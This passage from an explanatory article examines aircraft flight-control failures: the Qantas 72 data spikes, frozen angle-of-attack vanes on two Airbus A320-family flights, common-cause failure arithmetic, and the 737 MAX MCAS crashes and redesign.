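- **Outside review.** The regulator usually saw only the final design. EASA told the investigators that a certifying authority would not normally have looked closely at a change of this kind.

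A more specific requirement might not have helped either. If the specification had required the algorithm to withstand any fault in one ADIRU, Airbus would probably have considered the requirement met. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would have worked better, but engineers would have written one only if they had already suspected the problem.

The ATSB thought that a systematic check of the algorithm could probably have found the flaw. Engineers would have had to try all kinds of input in each mode of operation, and especially at the changes between modes. Such thorough testing is impossible for a whole flight control system but feasible for a small part of it. Suppose an engineer tested two spikes of fixed size, with the first lasting up to a second. Trying every start and end time within 2.2 seconds, in steps of 40 milliseconds, would take about 22,000 runs. Computers could have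 handled that many, but someone first had to decide that repeated spikes from one unit were worth testing.

### How did Airbus change the algorithm?

Airbus first responded with a new procedure for pilots. Eight days after the accident, it told A330 crews that if an ADIRU from this manufacturer showed an inertial fault, they should switch off its air data part as well. The fault happened again on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008. That crew switched off the air data 28 seconds after the spikes began, and the aircraft did not dive. But the unit kept sending inertial data, so Airbus revised the procedure again.

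New PRIM software then removed the flaw itself. It still averages angles 1 and 2 but no longer uses the 1.2-second hold. The PRIMs make additional consistency checks among the three angles and monitor each one for oscillation. If one keeps jumping, they reject that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight, even if no single jump lasts a full second. The rejected unit can also no longer trigger false stall warnings. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. By the end of 2011, EASA had certified the new software for all but one A330 and A340 model.

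The drawback of rejecting units more readily is that a unit stays rejected even after it recovers from a brief problem, which leaves the PRIMs with two sources and less ability to deal with another fault. Airbus also reviewed how the PRIMs handled other data from the ADIRUs and found that several more algorithms were vulnerable to repeated spikes. These weaknesses were minor and limited to flights on which one ADIRU was already unavailable.

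Northrop Grumman had a harder task, because it did not know exactly what had gone wrong in its unit. It first tried comparing the numbers and labels the unit sent with those it should have sent, but the extra work interfered with the unit's fastest tasks. The company instead made an existing check on outgoing messages more sensitive. The air data part now stops transmitting if the check fails twice in a row on two of its output lines. Previously, the unit reported a fault of that severity only after three failures in a row on every line.

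### Was the 2025 A320 pitch-down the same problem?

On 30 October 2025, another Airbus, a JetBlue A320 operating flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark, pitched down in smooth air while cruising at 35,000 feet. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

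The 1.2-second hold cannot have caused this event, because the A320's algorithm never had one. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a short notice based on preliminary American data, says the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened while control was switching from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another, according to the notice. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that the airline replaced a faulty ELAC 2.

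In a preliminary assessment, Airbus raised a concern about the design of the ELAC software, which the NTSB describes as a possible contributing factor. Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November 2025, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, airlines had to replace ELAC version L104 with the earlier L103+ or have the aircraft grounded. Airbus said publicly that intense solar radiation might corrupt data essential to the flight controls. The NTSB did not mention radiation in its preliminary findings, and its investigation was still under way in January 2026.

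If Airbus is right, the two events have something in common, since in both cases a computer corrupted data while the sensors worked. They differ in where the corruption occurred:

| | Qantas 72 | JetBlue 1230 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data went wrong | In an ADIRU, before the flight control computers | In a flight control computer, according to the preliminary evidence |
| Suspected trigger | Unknown; a particle strike is possible | Solar radiation, according to Airbus |
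| Role of the flight control software | It accepted a false angle under a rare timing | Possible contributing factor, details not established |
| Autopilot | Disconnected about two minutes before the dive | Stayed connected and corrected the dive |
| First remedy | New procedure for pilots | Return to an earlier ELAC version |

Where the error arises determines which defences can work. On Qantas 72, two working ADIRUs were sending the correct angle of attack, so a better comparison in the PRIMs could have stopped the false one. Comparing ADIRUs cannot catch an error that arises later, inside the flight control computer. Catching that error requires error-correcting memory, or a second channel that detects the wrong command before the elevators have moved far.

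## What happens when the wrong sensors outvote the right one?

Comparing sensors also fails if two of them go wrong in the same way, because the working one then looks faulty. Suppose two vanes have stuck at 4.4 degrees while the third correctly reads 1.4. The mean of the three is 3.4, which is 1 degree from each stuck vane and 2 degrees from the working one. Whenever two readings match, the third is twice as far from the mean, so a computer that rejects the reading with the largest deviation will reject the third.

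Voting measures agreement, which is good evidence of accuracy only if faulty sensors tend to disagree with one another. Frozen vanes may agree. In steady flight, working vanes all show nearly the same angle, so two that freeze within a minute or two of each other will probably stick at similar angles and continue to agree.

Ice caused the wrong sensors to outvote the right one on two Airbus A320-family aircraft, six years apart. The frozen readings were all close to 4 degrees, but stall protection failed in opposite ways on the two aircraft.

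| | XL Airways Germany 888T, November 2008 | Lufthansa 1829, November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A320, near Perpignan | A321, near Pamplona |
| Source of the water | A rinse three days earlier | Probably rain at take-off |
| Frozen readings | 4.2° and 3.8°, before correction for airflow around the fuselage | 4.2° and 4.6°, after correction |
| What the aircraft was doing | Slowing towards a stall | Climbing normally |
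| What the frozen readings implied | A safe angle | An angle beyond the limit |
| What the protection did | Nothing | Pushed the nose down |
| Outcome | All seven people on board died | The crew landed safely with 109 people on board |

### Why did the protection never act on flight 888T?

The BEA's *Information Sheet I* describes flight 888T as a check of the aircraft's systems before XL Airways returned the plane to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Hands across the sea*, by two BEA investigators (David and Sartorius, 2011), explains that maintenance workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got inside two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the vanes have electric heaters but the sensor bodies do not. The water froze on the internal bearings at about 32,000 feet. The third sensor kept working, and nothing warned the crew that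 the other two were blocked.

The crew planned to slow down until the protection activated. Airbus's manual for such checks specifies doing this at 14,000 feet, after a briefing on the speeds at which each function should activate. But an air traffic controller had refused the crew's request to perform manoeuvres, so they improvised the check during their approach to land. They began it at about 4,000 feet without stating the expected speeds.

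In the BEA's account, quoted by Albright (2016), the aircraft slowed through 107 knots, where the protection should have stopped the deceleration. Seven seconds later, at 99 knots and 2,910 feet, the stall warning sounded. That warning came from the third sensor, so the correct angle could still trigger an alarm even though the protection was not using it.

The speed scale gave no useful warning either. It normally marks the speeds at which the protection will act, but the BEA found that the marks were too low and moved in proportion to the aircraft's own speed. A simple model of lift shows why. In steady level flight, with the flaps unchanged, V²(α − α₀) stays constant, where V is the speed, α the angle of attack and α₀ the angle at which the wing produces no lift. The speed at which the wing would reach a limiting angle α_lim is then

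V_lim = V × √((α − α₀) / (α_lim − α₀))

Normally α rises as V falls, so V_lim stays the same. If α is frozen, V_lim falls along with V. Suppose, for illustration, that the square root is stuck at 0.6. The V_lim mark would be at 82 knots when the aircraft was flying at 136 and at 64 when it was flying at 107, so the pilots could never reach it by slowing down.

The missing protection would also have stopped the automatic trim from raising the nose further. Without it, the trim moved the horizontal tail all the way to its nose-up limit. After the stall warning, the captain added full thrust and pushed the stick forward. The flight controls then reverted to direct law, which has no automatic trim. With the tail still at its limit and the engines at full thrust, even full forward stick could not hold the nose down. Nobody used the manual trim wheel. The nose rose to 57 degrees, and the aircraft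 hit the sea about a minute after the first stall warning.

The frozen vanes were only part of the cause. If the crew had chosen a minimum speed in advance, they could have stopped the check when the protection failed to act at that speed. More height would also have given them more time to recover. Airbus's manual tells crews to prepare for the possibility that the system under test may not work. This crew had no training in check flights and relied on the protection to end the test.

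### Why did Lufthansa 1829 pitch down?

The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, describes the second case. The A321 left Bilbao in rain, and about eight minutes later two vanes froze as it climbed through 19,500 feet, where the outside temperature was −35 °C. The investigators examined all three sensors and found no damage or contamination to explain the blockage. The FAA attributes it to water freezing under part of the vane.

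The frozen angle was harmless until the rising Mach number lowered the angle at which the protection activates. By about 31,000 feet, the activation angle had dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen value of about 4.5 that the flight control computers were using.

The pilots saw the protection mark rising unusually fast on the speed scale. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to gain speed, which would help against a real stall but made this problem worse, because a higher Mach number lowered the activation angle further. With the autopilot engaged, the protection takes over only when the measured angle exceeds the activation angle by one degree. Manual flight has no such margin, so disconnecting the autopilot then triggered the protection at once.

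The protection lowers the nose until the measured angle falls to the activation angle, but the measurement was frozen and did not change. As the aircraft descended and gained speed, the activation angle fell further below the measured one. The nose dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the descent reached 4,000 feet per minute, even though the co-pilot was pulling the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back. The captain took over and pulled it fully back. The aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet after losing some 4,000 feet.

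Pulling back worked because the stick sets the target angle of attack while the protection is active. Releasing the stick commands the activation angle, and holding it fully back commands a somewhat higher maximum, which was 5.8 degrees when the protection activated. While that maximum stayed above the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, a pilot could command an angle above the reading, and the computers would raise the nose. But the maximum also falls as Mach number rises. At Mach 0.79, holding the aircraft level took about two-thirds of full back stick. At a high enough Mach number, the maximum would drop below the frozen reading and even full back stick would not be enough, which is the worst case EASA described.

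The computers rejected the working sensor about a minute after the protection activated. Even before the rejection, the sensor's correct reading had no influence on the protection because, as on the A330, the computers used the third angle only for checking.

### How did the crew force the reversion?

For almost an hour, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The pilots confirmed that their airspeed was correct by checking pitch and thrust against their handbook, but the handbook had no procedure for what was happening. Resetting the two flight augmentation computers, which calculate the speed limits among other things, had no effect. The aircraft's fault system then flagged sensor 3, the only one that was working.

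The pilots exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who suggested checking the angles and, if necessary, switching off the air data part of ADIRU 3. The crew tried this, but nothing changed because the computers were already excluding that unit. The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the ground soon after the pitch-down. About 40 minutes later, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and then that switching off the air data from ADIRU 2 might be enough.

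With ADIRU 3 rejected and ADIRU 2 switched off, only one source remained, so the aircraft reverted to alternate law. The protection disappeared, the captain could stop pulling on the stick, and the autopilot worked again. The crew had removed the function that was acting on the bad data, although the one remaining angle of attack reading still came from a frozen vane.

Airbus turned this into an emergency procedure on 8 December 2014, and European and American regulators made it compulsory within two days. Crews are to leave one air data source on and turn two off, without first working out which vanes are right. The FAA lists three signs that call for it:

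- The nose keeps dropping at a safe speed, and pulling the stick back doesn't stop it.
- In steady, level flight, the red strip for the maximum angle completely covers the strip for the activation angle.
- During a manoeuvre on autopilot with the speed brakes in, the activation strip jumps by more than 30 knots.

The two signs on the speed scale can appear while the autopilot is still flying, before the aircraft pitches down. If a crew responded to the moving strip by disconnecting the autopilot, as the Lufthansa crew did, they could start the dive they were trying to avoid.

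### How much difference does a shared cause make?

Suppose each sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, so its failure rate λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour. If failures are independent, the chance that a given pair fails in the same hour is λ². There are three pairs, so the chance that at least two of the three sensors fail is about

3λ² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or once in 3.3 billion hours.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each sensor's failures, 5 per cent, come from causes that disable all three sensors together. The chance becomes

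3((1 − β)λ)² + βλ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 5 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about once in 2 million hours.

Shared causes make double failures nearly 1,700 times as frequent. The independent rate would meet the certification limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion hours, but the rate with shared causes is five times the limit for hazardous failures. Meeting the catastrophic limit with these sensors would require fewer than one failure in 10,000 to be shared. Making each sensor ten times as reliable cuts independent double failures a hundredfold, but shared failures only tenfold if β stays the same.

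The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and three working sensors at the start of each hour. If a failed vane could go unnoticed for up to 100 hours, independent double failures would rise to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still well below the shared rate. The calculation also counts any two failures, whether or not the wrong readings agree. Independent faults would seldom produce matching angles, so the gap between the two rates is probably larger for failures in which two wrong sensors outvote the right one.

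On both flights, the shared cause left one sensor working. If every shared failure did that, the same 5 per cent would produce 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ such events per hour. Ordinary single failures would still be more common, so if one sensor disagreed with two others, the majority would be right about 38 times in 39. Voting is therefore a sensible way to choose a reading, but an error rate of about 1 in 39 is far too high for a function that can override the pilot.

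The 5 per cent is an assumption, and the real share varies with circumstances. After the rinse at Perpignan, a double failure was much more likely on that aircraft than any fleet average would suggest. A shared cause does not always produce matching errors. In a case the ATSB investigated, blocked drain holes in the pitot probes corrupted all three airspeeds at various times during take-off and climb. The computers detected the fault and disconnected the autopilot and autothrust, and the crew landed safely.

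### Which defences work against a shared cause?

#### Sensors of different makes

EASA found that some older sensors, including the model on the Lufthansa aircraft, seemed more vulnerable to bad weather than the latest Thales model. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2015-0135R3* (2018) requires airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with that model. It allows but doesn't require one of the older models in the standby position, so an aircraft may carry two makes.

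This arrangement should make freezing less likely, but it offers limited protection against a fault that the two Thales sensors share. The computers use the different sensor only for checking, and the two Thales sensors can outvote it if they fail together.

Aviation Week's *AOA Anxiety* reported that a production fault had left oil residue inside some Thales sensors. EASA ordered airlines to trace the suspect units by serial number, but its *AD No.: 2012-0236R1* notes that workshops might have modified some and relabelled them with the newer part number. Two sensors with different part numbers could therefore contain the same defect.

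Sensors of different makes can also fail together if they share mounting parts. When all the vanes on an A330 jammed during a climb, investigators suspected the conic plates they were mounted on. Airbus had approved those plates for both Thales and Goodrich sensors, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2014-0103* (2014). Airlines had to fit flat plates instead, but a mistake in Airbus's instructions introduced another shared cause of error, leading to several incorrect installations that slightly shifted the measured angle.

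#### Checks against physics

A check against physics can expose two matching errors because it doesn't rely on a majority. Flight 888T had such a check, which compared the aircraft's weight as one computer calculated it from the angle of attack with the weight another calculated from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. In the simple model of lift, a frozen angle reading would make the first figure fall by 38 per cent as the aircraft slowed from 136 to 107 knots in 28 seconds, which is too fast for fuel burn to explain.

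The disagreement produced the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, on a cockpit screen, but the crew did not notice it. The message would have directed them to the weight rather than the vanes, and the protection took no account of it. To prevent the accident, the check would have had to warn the crew clearly that the protection might not work.

Airbus later improved the monitoring inside the flight control computers. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation published an order requiring software, version L97+, that was better at detecting blocked vanes, including several at once. After further reports of multiple blockages, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required another upgrade, L99. These changes addressed how the computers compared the vanes, which the BEA's four recommendations after flight 888T had not covered. Those recommendations concerned check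 flights, equipment testing, changes of control law and stall recovery.

#### A way for pilots to remove the protection

Switching off air data sources works whatever caused the vanes to agree, but only if the crew realises that the protection is at fault and has enough height. The Lufthansa crew lost 4,000 feet before levelling off and needed 55 minutes and help from the ground to find the solution. A written procedure removes most of that delay, but pilots might then switch off a protection that is working correctly, so the signs it lists have to be specific. The procedure would not have helped on flight 888T, where the protection failed to act.

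EASA now lets airlines delete the procedure from the A320-family flight manual once an aircraft has suitable sensors and software. That is reasonable if the new monitoring detects every likely kind of blockage, but regulators have misjudged this before. In December 2012, after the A330 incident, EASA required a similar procedure for A330s and A340s, then had airlines remove it once they had replaced the conic plates. EASA again required a similar procedure for those aircraft in December 2014, after Lufthansa 1829.

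## Why did the 737 MAX act on one sensor when its two disagreed?

MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down on the two 737 MAX flights that crashed in 2018 and 2019, used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes at a time. The vanes' readings differed by 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and by as much as 59 on Ethiopian 302, so any comparison would have shown that one was faulty. The crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing redesigned the function.

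### What was MCAS for?

The MAX has larger engines than the earlier 737NG, and they sit higher and farther forward. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2020), the engines make the control column feel too light in a few unusual situations, such as a tight turn or the approach to a stall. US rules require the column to be harder to pull in these situations than it would otherwise be on the MAX.

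Boeing met the requirement with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep raising it. MCAS was meant to restore the feel of the column, not to protect against a stall as the system on an Airbus does.

MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees, so one activation could last about nine seconds. It moved the tail less at high Mach numbers, where the tail has more effect.

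Even one full activation moved the tail 2.5 units, a large change on a cockpit trim scale that runs from 0, fully nose-down, to 17. One unit is about one degree. Ethiopian 302 took off with the tail at 5.6 units, so two full activations would have left it at 0.6. The control column moves only the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, and these cannot make up for a tail that is far out of position.

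A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset the function, and if the measured angle of attack was still too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Each activation started from the tail's current position, with no limit on the total movement. A vane stuck at a high angle could therefore make MCAS repeat for as long as the pilot kept correcting it. Pulling back on the control column normally stops automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but MCAS bypassed this cutout because it was designed to act while the pilot was pulling.

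### Why did each flight use only one vane?

The MAX has two flight control computers, but only one ran MCAS on a given flight, using the angle-of-attack vane on its own side. The computers normally alternated from flight to flight. The second vane served the other computer, and MCAS did not compare the two readings.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military tanker, that compared readings from two vanes. Pilots could also override the tanker's system with the control column. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, contrasts this system with the airliner's.

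The MAX's first version of MCAS was also more limited than the final one. It was for high-speed manoeuvres, could move the tail only 0.6 degrees, and activated only when both the load factor and the angle of attack were high. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the load factor is normal, and therefore removed the load-factor condition, which had been the only independent check on the angle-of-attack reading. Boeing also raised the limit on tail movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

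Boeing could rely on a single vane because its safety assessment classed a false MCAS activation in normal flight as only "major", so the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic did not prohibit the design. That classification assumed that pilots would cope with the failure, but two of the three crews known to have faced it did not.

### What happened on Lion Air 610?

Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Its left vane had a constant error of about 21 degrees. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the sensor was a second-hand part from Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop. An earlier repair had left it miscalibrated.

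A proper installation test would have revealed the error. An engineer gave investigators photographs of a cockpit display as proof that the test had been done, but the investigators could not confirm that the photographs showed the right aircraft.

The same fault had triggered MCAS on the previous flight. That crew eventually used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor, and flew on to Jakarta. They reported the false speed and altitude readings afterwards, but not the stall warning or their use of the switches. The Indonesian investigators, the KNKT, identified poor reporting by pilots as one of the causes (Bellamy, 2019).

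#### The first five minutes

According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the captain's control column began to shake as the nose lifted on the accident flight. The shaking, which is the 737's stall warning, continued for most of the flight. The left ADIRU also used the false angle to calculate speed and altitude, so the captain's display showed 164 knots when the first officer's showed 173, and later 340 feet against 570. Messages indicated that the speeds and altitudes disagreed, but did not mention the vane.

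About two minutes after the stall warning began, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which prevented MCAS from acting. Neither pilot appears to have known that this was why the problem eased. They were looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which the first officer took more than a minute to find. Meanwhile the flaps went back up, with no recorded discussion, and MCAS started again.

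Over the next five and a quarter minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, for about 96 seconds in total. The crew countered with about two minutes of nose-up trim, which took longer because the pilots' switches moved the tail more slowly than MCAS did. The captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet while the first officer read the checklist and answered an air traffic controller who kept giving them new headings.

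#### The last minute

The captain then asked the first officer to take control, without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer made shorter corrections:

| MCAS starts (UTC) | Duration | Tail position afterwards | First officer's pull on the column | Nose-up trim that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 units | Not given | 1 s |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) | 5 s |
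| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) | 2 s |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) | 2 s |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ended | Not given | Not given | None |

In this minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds, while the crew trimmed it up for only 10. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute by 23:31:46, and the data recording stopped eight seconds later.

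Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, meaning a tail surface that moves without a command. The agency had concluded from the previous flight that an average crew with no warning could diagnose and handle the fault. But the evidence came from only two crews, and one of them had failed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an FAA risk analysis that December estimated that the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

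### What happened on Ethiopian 302?

Ethiopian 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Its left vane failed just after lift-off, according to the Ethiopian investigators' final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right vane's never exceeded 15.3.

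The captain's column began to shake, and the left speed and altitude displays began to read too low. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt. But the false angle had produced a false minimum speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. It disconnected after about half a minute, with the aircraft descending at 1,400 feet per minute. Four seconds later the flaps were up and MCAS activated.

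| Time (UTC) | Event | Tail position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation, 9 s | 2.1 units, from 4.6 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 s | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS activation, about 7 s | Not given |
| 05:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 s | 2.3 units |
| About 05:40:38 | Crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, with no effect | 2.3 units |
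| About 05:43:11 | Electric trim is back on; two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 units |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS activation, about 5 s | 1.0 unit |
| 05:43:44 | Recordings end | Not given |

The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, the central step of the FAA's procedure, and the crew did so about 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. But the captain had undone only the second activation, so the tail was still 2.3 units further nose-down than before the first. The switches also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so they could move the tail only by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working.

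High speed made the problem worse. The engines stayed near take-off thrust, and the aircraft accelerated from 267 knots at the first activation to about 367. This nearly doubled the aerodynamic load on the tail. For two and a half minutes the pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds, about 43 kilograms, and could barely keep the aircraft climbing.

The pilots then appear to have switched the electric trim back on. The recorded nose-up inputs were very short, and five seconds after the last one, MCAS moved the tail again. At the end of the recording, the aircraft was pointing more than 40 degrees down at about 500 knots.

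### Where do the investigators disagree?

All three investigating authorities agree that MCAS acted on false data from the left vane, but they disagree about what broke the vane and how much the crew's actions mattered.

The Ethiopian report attributes the false readings to a failure of the vane's heater, caused by electrical faults that had existed since Boeing built the aircraft. The NTSB (2023) calls this unsupported by the evidence and concludes that an object, most likely a bird, struck the vane and broke it off. The BEA agrees, and cites the sensor manufacturer's wind-tunnel tests and failure analysis. It says investigators in Addis Ababa received these results in September 2019, but the final report left them out.

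The American and French explanation fits the recording better. The heater keeps ice off the vane, so a heater failure alone would not make the reading jump by tens of degrees just after take-off on a clear morning. An impact could explain both the jump and the anti-ice warning a few seconds later, because losing the vane would also break the heater's wires.

On the crew, the Ethiopian conclusions are narrow. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS". The BEA wanted the report to add several contributing factors:

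- The crew did not carry out the full stall-recovery and unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS first acted.
- The captain persisted in trying to engage the autopilot.
- The captain used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust.
- The airline sent pilots information about MCAS through a tablet system that could not show whether they had understood it.

As FlightGlobal reported, the NTSB had also objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

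The French criticism is strongest on thrust. The unreliable-airspeed procedure required the crew to turn off the autothrottle and set engine power to 80 per cent, but the engines were running at about 94 per cent. A slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. But one broken vane had caused both a stall warning, which required the pilots to lower the nose, and a speed disagreement, which required them to hold it 10 degrees up. The first officer had 361 hours of flying experience, and the captain's training on the differences between the 737NG and the MAX had been computer-based.

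The BEA also notes that crews in simulator sessions found it instinctive to use trim to relieve the force on the control column. But they were taking part in an evaluation of the accident, and surprise can weaken even practised responses. Better use of trim and thrust would probably have given the Ethiopian crew more time, but one failed sensor had created the need for it.

### Would the AOA DISAGREE alert have helped?

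Boeing intended every MAX to show an AOA DISAGREE message when the two vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. On most aircraft the message did not work, because the display software enabled it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, planned to correct it in a 2020 software update, and did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash.

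The message did not appear on either accident flight, although the sensors disagreed by far more than the amount needed to trigger it. The software could blank the message below 400 feet, but a working alert would still have been visible for about a minute before MCAS first acted on each flight.

The message might not have changed what the pilots did, because it would have shown that the vanes disagreed but not that one of them was about to move the tail. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* lists the lack of guidance on MCAS in the flight manuals as another contributing factor in the Lion Air accident. The Ethiopian pilots did receive a clue about the vane. At 05:42:54 both read out "left alpha vane" from the anti-ice caution, but sixteen seconds later the captain asked for the autopilot again.

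The alert would have been more useful to mechanics. On the flight before Lion Air 610, it would have pointed to a part they had just replaced, and the crew could have logged it. GlobalSpec notes from the Indonesian findings that without the alert, maintenance staff lacked a clue to the wrongly calibrated sensor. With it, they would still have had to act, but they would have been looking for a faulty vane, not only a problem with airspeed and altitude.

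The alert also shows that comparing the vanes was not technically difficult. The MAX already had software to compare them in its displays, where a fault could produce only a message, but MCAS had no such check even though it could move the tail.

### What did Boeing's safety assessment assume?

In its functional hazard assessment of a false MCAS activation, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, pull back on the control column, and then use trim to relieve the force on it. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing assumed they would use the cutout switches.

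According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, during which MCAS would move the tail 0.8 degrees. But on the accident flights, the first nose-up trim came 11 seconds after the first automatic movement on Lion Air 610 and 14 seconds after it on Ethiopian 302. By then MCAS had finished a nearly full movement of the tail. The Ethiopian captain had already responded in one sense by pulling on the column, but that did not put the tail back.

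In its assessment, Boeing treated repeated activations as no worse than one because it assumed that pilots would fully correct the trim each time. Lion Air's captain managed this for several minutes with constant effort, but when the first officer corrected only part of each movement, the errors added up.

Boeing also tested the failure in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but it did not reproduce a faulty vane. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with a shaking column, false speed readings and several warnings at the same time. Even so, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and had judged the result "catastrophic".

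AirlineRatings quotes the KNKT as finding the assumptions about pilots "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA classification of Major" (the FHA is the hazard assessment). The failed vane caused both the nose-down movement and the alarms that made a quick response less likely. This was a common-cause failure that affected both the aircraft and the crew, who were the safeguard.

A rough calculation shows how reliable that safeguard had to be. Suppose a vane gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate allowed for a major failure. To keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to cope. Two of the three flights known to have had false activations crashed. At that failure rate, the chance of losing at least two of the three would have been about three in 100 million. Three flights are too few to estimate the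 real rate, but they are enough to rule out one as low as one in 10,000.

### How does the redesigned MCAS work?

The FAA required that a safe outcome after a tail-control failure should no longer depend on how quickly pilots carried out a procedure. Boeing made several changes, so that one could limit the damage if another failed:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Vanes | One per flight | Both |
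| Response to a disagreement | None | MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight |
| Repetition | Possible five seconds after each use of the pilots' trim switches | One activation until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Total movement | Up to 2.5° each time, without an overall limit | Up to 2.5° per activation, plus an overall limit that leaves the pilots enough elevator control |
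| Check between computers | None on trim commands | Each computer checks the other's trim commands |

#### Comparing the vanes

MCAS now shuts down if the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time while the flaps are up. The FAA says Boeing chose this threshold to allow for sensor tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The error was about four times the threshold on one accident flight and about ten times on the other.

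Smaller errors go through a second filter. The computer takes the middle of three numbers: the left angle, the right angle and its previous result. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the vanes now read 4 and 8, the new result is 4. If the vane that read 8 then swings back to 2, the result stays at 4, because 4 is the middle of 2, 4 and 4.

When both readings rise from a low angle, this filter's output follows the lower one, so MCAS activates only after both have passed the threshold. A vane that reads five degrees too high cannot trigger it alone, but one that reads five degrees too low can delay an activation that the pilot should feel.

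The new MCAS still relies on a single vane in one case. If an ADIRU detects an electrical fault and marks one vane's angle as invalid, the computers continue with the other vane's. A fault in that vane could then cause a false activation, but the FAA considers two independent failures on one flight extremely improbable. Two vanes that froze at similar angles could also pass the comparison, since the computers have no third reading to check them against.

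#### Limiting the movement

The other changes matter most when the comparison misses a fault. Using the trim switches now pauses MCAS without resetting it. When the pilot releases them, MCAS may finish its original movement of the tail if the angle of attack is still rising, but it cannot start a new one. Once the angle falls, MCAS moves the tail back.

The overall limit applies to how far the tail has moved from its position when MCAS first activated. If it has moved too far, MCAS shuts down, early enough for the pilots to hold the aircraft level with the column alone. Boeing also stressed in its statement on the Lion Air report that pilots would always be able to override MCAS with just the column.

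While reviewing the new design, Boeing and the FAA found that a rare fault inside a flight control computer could also move the tail and require a prompt response from the pilots. To guard against this, each computer now calculates what the trim command should be and, if the other's command differs for a total of one second, blocks that command and takes over.

### What does the aircraft lose when MCAS switches off?

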